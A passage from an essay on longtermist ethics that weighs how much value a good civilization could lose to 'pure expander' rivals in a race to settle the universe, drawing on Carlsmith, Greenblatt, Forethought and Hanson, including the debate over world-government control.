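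### Putting odds on it

In his talk, Carlsmith said he was surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence wins in space. He worried about an arms race with pure expanders, who might enjoy building the weapons. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied in the comments that defence was significantly more likely than not to win, with a probability of perhaps 80 percent. On that view, doing nothing about pure expanders would lose roughly 20 percent of the future's expected value.

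The second number follows from the first only if a civilization loses little when defence wins and almost everything when it doesn't. If the loss is 5 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second, the expected loss is 22 percent. If a weak defender still keeps half the value, the expected loss is 14 percent. An average of 22 percent also obscures the fact that the civilization has a good chance of losing little and a smaller chance of losing nearly everything. Greenblatt therefore wants serious precautions wherever defence is weak, and while nobody knows whether it is.

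Greenblatt treats vacuum decay separately because it gains nobody any resources. He gives about a 40 percent chance that agents in our universe could trigger it, well above the 25 percent in *Destroying the universe*. His estimate relies on what the best-informed people have reported, while *Destroying the universe* bases its figure on a chain of guesses about physics that no experiment can yet test. All of these figures, including the 80 percent, are personal judgements.

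A neighbour's threat to trigger vacuum decay would put the happy civilization at a competitive disadvantage. The happy civilization would give up a great deal of territory to stop the neighbour from carrying it out, and a neighbour that cared less about the future would know that. Accidental vacuum decay would not be a competitive disadvantage, since it would ruin a pure expander's galaxies too.

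## Values that cannot wait or cannot copy

Greenblatt's figure of a 20 percent loss, like most of the calculations so far, assumes that the value a civilization loses is proportional to the number of galaxies it loses to rivals. That assumption fits a civilization that wants as many happy lives as possible. A civilization with different values could lose half the universe but little of what it cares about, or lose almost everything it cares about without losing any territory.

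Comparing such cases requires a definition of "half as good". Under the definition in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a future is half as good as the best achievable one if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between that best future and extinction. The essay is part of *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series led by the philosopher William MacAskill on how good the future would be if humanity survives.

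### What half a universe is worth

Suppose the happy civilization and the pure expander each end up with 10 billion of the reachable universe's 20 billion galaxies, and the happy civilization wastes none of its share.

If value is proportional to resources, the happy civilization has half of what it could have had. Forethought calls such views linear. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Linear views can seem fanatical because they imply that a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a free and happy society of a hundred billion people in one solar system.

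Other values are quickly satiated. If n is the number of galaxies full of happy lives, a simple formula for such a value is

$$V = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

One galaxy gives half of all possible value, nine give 90 percent, and no number gives more than 100 percent. A civilization that gets 10 billion galaxies instead of 20 billion loses one part in 20 billion of the value. A civilization with these values has almost no reason to race, and could let the pure expander have nearly everything in exchange for being left alone.

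The third kind of value depends on acting soon. Suppose a happy year counts for 2 percent less with each year of waiting. A settlement 100 light-years away then starts at 13 percent of the value of one at home, and a settlement in Andromeda starts at a fraction with more than 20,000 zeros after the decimal point. This civilization loses no measurable value if it loses ten billion distant galaxies. But if the rival lives ten light-years away, the border also runs through the nearby stars, and with ships close to the speed of light the civilization loses about 47 percent of its value.

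Such a civilization also cannot defer happiness without losing most of its value. If it spent its first 40 years only on probes, as the frontier colonists in the earlier example did, it would lose 55 percent. If it waited a thousand years, about two billionths of the value would remain.

| What the civilization values | Value left with half the universe | What it can least afford |
|---|---|---|
| Happy lives, in proportion to resources | 50% | Losing or burning territory |
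| Happy lives, with one galaxy giving half the value | All but one part in 10 billion | Suffering elsewhere, on some versions |
| Happy lives soon, at a 2% yearly discount | 53% with a rival ten light-years away, nearly 100% with one in Andromeda | Delay |

Civilizations with different kinds of value make good trading partners. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of one group that wants a pleasant human society and another that wants the greatest possible total of happiness. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies, each gets nearly everything it wants. An impatient civilization could likewise trade distant galaxies for nearby stars. The paperclip civilization would probably accept that offer. A pure expander might not, because it needs nearby stars to power its first launches.

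### When a satiable value stops being easy to satisfy

Forethought doubts that many plausible values are satiable. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including places nobody here can reach, then other civilizations have probably already supplied a vast amount of value. The happy civilization adds only a tiny amount to that total, and over such a small range value increases almost linearly. Losing half its galaxies then roughly halves the difference it makes, just as on a linear view.

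The limit could instead apply only to the difference one civilization makes, and then a lot depends on what the rival does with its half. Suppose the pure expander's galaxies contain suffering, and the happy civilization scores happy and suffering galaxies separately on the same curve. With 10 billion happy galaxies and one galaxy of suffering, the total is about 1 − 0.5, or half the possible value. With 10 billion of each, the total is zero, no better than extinction. Forethought thinks it more plausible that there is no limit to how bad suffering can get, which would make the total far below zero.

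The civilization could also subtract the suffering galaxies from the happy ones first and apply the curve to the remainder. One bad galaxy among billions then makes no difference. But when the two sides are almost exactly balanced, a single extra happy galaxy lifts the total from zero to a half, which Forethought finds strange. It concludes that few plausible values are easy to satisfy. The argument is fairly persuasive for values that an impartial observer would hold. Most of it wouldn't apply to a civilization that wanted a good life for its own people and didn't care what happened beyond its borders.

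Value also depends on how well a civilization uses its territory. Forethought expects the best uses of a galaxy to be far better than typical ones, just as a few cities are far larger than the rest. A civilization that keeps 40 percent of the universe and uses it 1 percent as well as possible achieves 0.4 percent of the possible value, while one that keeps 10 percent and uses it half as well as possible achieves 5 percent. A civilization that gives up some understanding of happiness to gain territory could therefore lose much more value than it gains.

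A future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value might still be wonderful for everyone in it. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, who co-wrote the essays, warns against imagining such a future as barren.

### What a rival will do and a good civilization won't

In his talk, Carlsmith lists several disadvantages that a civilization cannot remove by copying its rival. Two of them, the need to reflect and the need to keep values from drifting, came up earlier. The others concern what a good civilization refuses to do and whom it has to protect.

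A rival willing to lie, cheat and steal gains little by it in most of the race to expand, because the obstacles are dust, gas and distance, which deception doesn't affect. Where a lie does help, it mainly gains the rival time. A rival that breaks an agreed pause and launches a year early gains 5 percentage points of the reachable universe from a neighbour ten light-years away, but only 0.0005 points from one 100,000 light-years away. The speed of light and the size of the universe therefore put a fairly low limit on what a civilization can lose by being honest, except between close neighbours.

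They do not cap the cost of refusing to strike first, although the deep-space backups described earlier would reduce that danger.

Extortion is harder to deal with. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources. A pure expander could threaten to fill one of its galaxies with suffering unless the happy civilization gave up ten of its own. Easy defence makes this worse because nobody could reach the victims to rescue them. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less inclined to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat. A firm policy of never giving in would remove the motive for such threats, but a civilization that cares about the victims may find it hard to keep to. Forethought says it has not studied this closely.

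Some competitive methods are bad in themselves. For example, the fastest way to build an economy might involve exploitation or tyranny. Carlsmith points out that liberal societies have done well for about a century, which is weak evidence about the full range of possible political strategies.

How much a group loses by refusing such a method depends on where it competes. Suppose cruelty lets a group triple its solar collectors every year, while a decent group manages a factor of 2.7. If they share one star, the decent group has 40 percent of the collectors after four years and 26 percent after ten. If each has its own star, the decent group only takes about five months longer to grow 80-fold. With a neighbour ten light-years away, launching five months late means losing about 2 percentage points of territory.

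A civilization that adopted the cruel method and dropped it after launch would also do limited harm. Ten billion people might suffer for the 31 years it takes to mine Mercury. If happiness and suffering simply add up, ten billion happy people around one other star would make up for that in another 31 years. But many people reject that kind of addition, so they cannot copy the cruel method.

### Protecting the frail and resisting persuasion

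A civilization of biological people has bodies to protect, and its rival does not. Carlsmith separates three things that usually go together: the labour, the values that direct it, and whatever those values are about. Parents who hire a guard for their children supply the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children need not be able to fight. Similarly, machines could do all the racing and defending for people who stay at home. Carlsmith is certain that human workers would lose to machines in the long run, but that does not mean human values would lose too.

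Shielding the people takes little material. A thousand iron shields, each 10 km on a side and 250 km thick as before, would weigh about a fifth as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid. They could cover habitats for ten billion people, with ten million in each. They would protect against a sweep across a galaxy, but a neighbour ten light-years away could aim at individual habitats. The people would also remain useful as hostages, even though shielding them takes little material.

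Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others, and physical limits do least to cap this kind of loss. Arguments, like signed orders, can overtake any probe. They need no fuel for braking, and persuading one colony gains its whole galaxy. If a pure expander persuaded one in ten of its neighbour's colonies to change sides, the neighbour's share would fall from 50 percent to 45 percent.

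Colonies could protect themselves by accepting only signed messages from home, but they would also reject good arguments from anyone else, including strangers who had noticed a mistake. Forethought raises the possibility of ideas that a mind is likely to adopt merely by considering them, and that then discourage any further change. Nobody knows whether such ideas exist. If they do, cosmic expansion will eventually stop them from spreading between groups of galaxies, but only after some 150 billion years.

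### Whether the probes would suffer

The race itself could also create suffering. In an early online debate about deferral, one commenter asked whether the probes would have feelings. A probe that ran out of energy might experience something like starvation. If most probes failed, or if the survivors had to spend most of their resources on defence, the probes' suffering might outweigh the happiness they were meant to create.

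The proponent of deferral replied that probes consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation. The commenter agreed that a probe would be on standby for most of its journey, but thought that good control software would still contain error signals, which might be painful, and that factories and weapons would need managers. The proponent answered that even if the control systems felt as bad as possible, the happy lives would get far more resources and run under better conditions, since machines that must work quickly run hot. The commenter conceded that they had been at least somewhat too pessimistic.

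Armstrong and Sandberg's figures support the proponent. Sending forty antimatter probes to each of 4.13 billion galaxies would take about 165 billion probes. If every probe carried a suffering mind, these minds would somewhat outnumber all the humans who have ever lived. At Bostrom's ten billion biological humans per star, they would equal the population around about 17 stars. A civilization that values happiness in proportion to its amount would find that much suffering negligible. But suppose a civilization scores suffering separately and reaches half its possible value with a single happy star system. Then 17 star systems of suffering would cancel nearly everything it had achieved. A cautious civilization could avoid the problem by designing control software that feels nothing, if it could tell whether software has feelings.

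The calculation also applies only to the happy civilization. A pure expander creates no happy lives to weigh against the probes, so the moral value of its territory would depend entirely on what its control systems feel.

### Choosing the worst possible rival

One could object that the comparison is unfair because it lets a pessimist choose whichever possible set of values is best suited to winning, then report that good values would lose to it. A listener at Carlsmith's talk made the related point that many of the listed disadvantages could apply just as easily to bad values. A cruel civilization might also have rules it refuses to break or frail creatures it wants to protect.

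Carlsmith largely accepts this. He says it would be surprising if no possible values had any advantage over good ones, and that pure expanders are a strange special case. This gives him some hope, because whatever process produces real competitors may never produce pure expanders. He also doubts that competitors can be put in a single ranking from weakest to strongest, since the winner can depend on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

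He still worries because refusing to lie or harm could be a handicap against many rivals, including ordinary ones, and because selection still favours partial versions of the pure expander, even if a complete one never appears.

The objection mainly affects how to read the numbers. If p is the chance that a pure expander ever arises nearby and C is the share of value lost when one does, the expected loss is pC. The two-neighbours thought experiment sets p to 1. If p is instead 0.1 and C is Greenblatt's estimate of roughly 20 percent, the expected loss is about 2 percent.

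### What a universe of pure expanders might hold

Carlsmith thinks a universe full of pure expanders may have some value, though people usually assume it would be worthless. Pure expanders would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep getting cleverer, so they would not be mindless. They would be conscious if consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own states. They would have goals and sometimes achieve them, which might bring something like pleasure. They might cooperate with one another. Competing expanders might also keep inventing new strategies, as species do in an ecosystem, which could make their universe more varied than one full of paperclips.

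Carlsmith has doubts about each of these. When a powerful process selects for only one of two things, they tend to diverge, however closely they went together before. Advantageous cooperation is not the same as love, and it gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak. He also questions the hope that beauty is just good function, as in a gazelle, by noting that missiles aren't very beautiful. The expanders would also still have wars. He compares the result to nature today, which some people admire and others find horrifying.

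Another listener suggested that a superintelligent expander might do best by releasing a simple blight with hardly any intelligence in each galaxy. Carlsmith replied that a blight would probably lose to cleverer competitors, though it could survive where there were none. If only two civilizations are in reach and each can easily defend its territory, the blight might face no such competitors on the expander's side of the border.

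Forethought considers a similar hope, that any ambitious civilization would produce some value by accident because knowledge, complex life and feats of engineering are good in themselves as well as useful. But an expander would stop learning wherever learning no longer helped it to expand, much as someone who reads to be well informed ends up with far fewer books than someone who loves owning them.

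A further reason for doubt is that energy used to launch probes cannot also power minds. An expander that used up its galaxies' energy to expand faster would leave few minds to have good or bad experiences, so its territory would probably have almost no value, positive or negative. An expander that kept its galaxies running for defence could support a great many minds.

Let w be the value of a galaxy in the pure expander's hands, compared with 1 for a galaxy of happy lives. If the happy civilization has a share S left for its own ends and the expander holds a share H, the total value is

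$$S + wH$$

In the report's first example, S was 0.40 and H was 0.55. If w is 0.01, the expander's share adds only about half a percentage point. If w is −0.5, the total falls to 0.125, and if w is below −0.73, the total is negative and an empty universe would have been better. For someone who values happiness in proportion to its amount, uncertainty about what the expanders feel could matter more than several percentage points of territory.

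### Stopping pure expanders from arising

A civilization could avoid all these losses by ensuring that no pure expander ever appears. The mildest version of this that Carlsmith describes would forbid anyone to create a mind with such values. Stronger versions would limit settlement, reproduction, technical progress or the build-up of weapons. He likens them to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him.

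Carlsmith is unsure that such control is possible. The controlling body would have to anticipate conflicts within itself and changes in its surroundings. It would have to prevent selection from favouring growth at any level, from single minds to whole institutions, while leaving people free to learn and change their values for the better. Those who asked for control might also unintentionally get a tyranny, or something like a guild that protects its members by keeping everyone else out.

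He still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of this control, at least over pure expanders. His guarded support rests on a judgement that unrestrained competition might turn out very badly, not on an estimate of how much territory would be lost.

Such an estimate would help to decide the matter. Suppose control would certainly keep pure expanders from arising, but has a chance r of going wrong and ruining the future completely. For a civilization that wants to minimize its expected loss, it is worthwhile only if

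$$r < pC$$

If a pure expander has a 10 percent chance of arising and would take 22 percent of the value, control has to be at least 97.8 percent safe to be worthwhile. If the chance is 50 percent and the loss is 90 percent, control is worthwhile even with a 45 percent chance of ruin. A low physical cap on the loss from competition weakens the case for control, because no government in history could promise close to 97.8 percent safety over such a long time.

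Hanson thinks control is the greater danger. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he predicts that a world government will form within a few centuries and manage economic competition, population and changes in values. It will then notice that a single independent colony that kept spreading could undo its work. Since distant colonies are hard to control, the simplest answer is to let nobody leave. This would put the civilization at a great disadvantage if it ever met alien expanders, but those in charge might not give much weight to a meeting perhaps a billion years away.

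In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson ranks a permanent government that blocks all departures as the most likely thing to keep humanity from the stars, ahead of a catastrophe that permanently ends civilization. The loss again depends on what one values. If value scales linearly with resources, staying in one solar system loses all but about one part in 10²² of the possible value, far more than any neighboring civilization that cared only about expansion would take. A civilization whose values one star could satisfy would lose very little.

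In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson also asks whether a world government would decay with no rival to take its place. He argues by analogy: software grows tangled until its owners replace it, older firms grow more slowly, and industries with only a few firms innovate less. He leaves the question open. Such decay seems at odds with his fear of a permanent ban, since a decaying government would eventually let someone escape. He answers that once there is nothing left to invent, the government would only have to stay in control and would not need to adapt.

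To have a 90 percent chance of preventing every escape for a million years, a government would have to keep its chance of failure below about 1 in 100,000 per century. A reader of Hanson's first essay pointed out that thousands of people escape each year even from North Korea, and wondered what sort of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. Carlsmith's mildest ban would require the same low failure rate. It forbids only one kind of mind, but to enforce it a government would have to inspect every mind in every colony.

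Hanson suspects that the wish for such control comes from our past. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, he describes it as the outlook of foragers, who used shared norms to keep competition from undermining the values of a small band. He argues that wealth and peace have made people more willing to indulge it. This might explain why the wish is common, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

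Hanson and Carlsmith differ most over what free settlement would produce. Hanson wants a galaxy of independent colonies, varied enough to restart what he regards as healthy cultural evolution. He accepts that Earth might soon have to fight for its independence against the colonists' powerful and very strange descendants. Carlsmith fears that the same process, if left unchecked, would produce settlers who care only about expansion.
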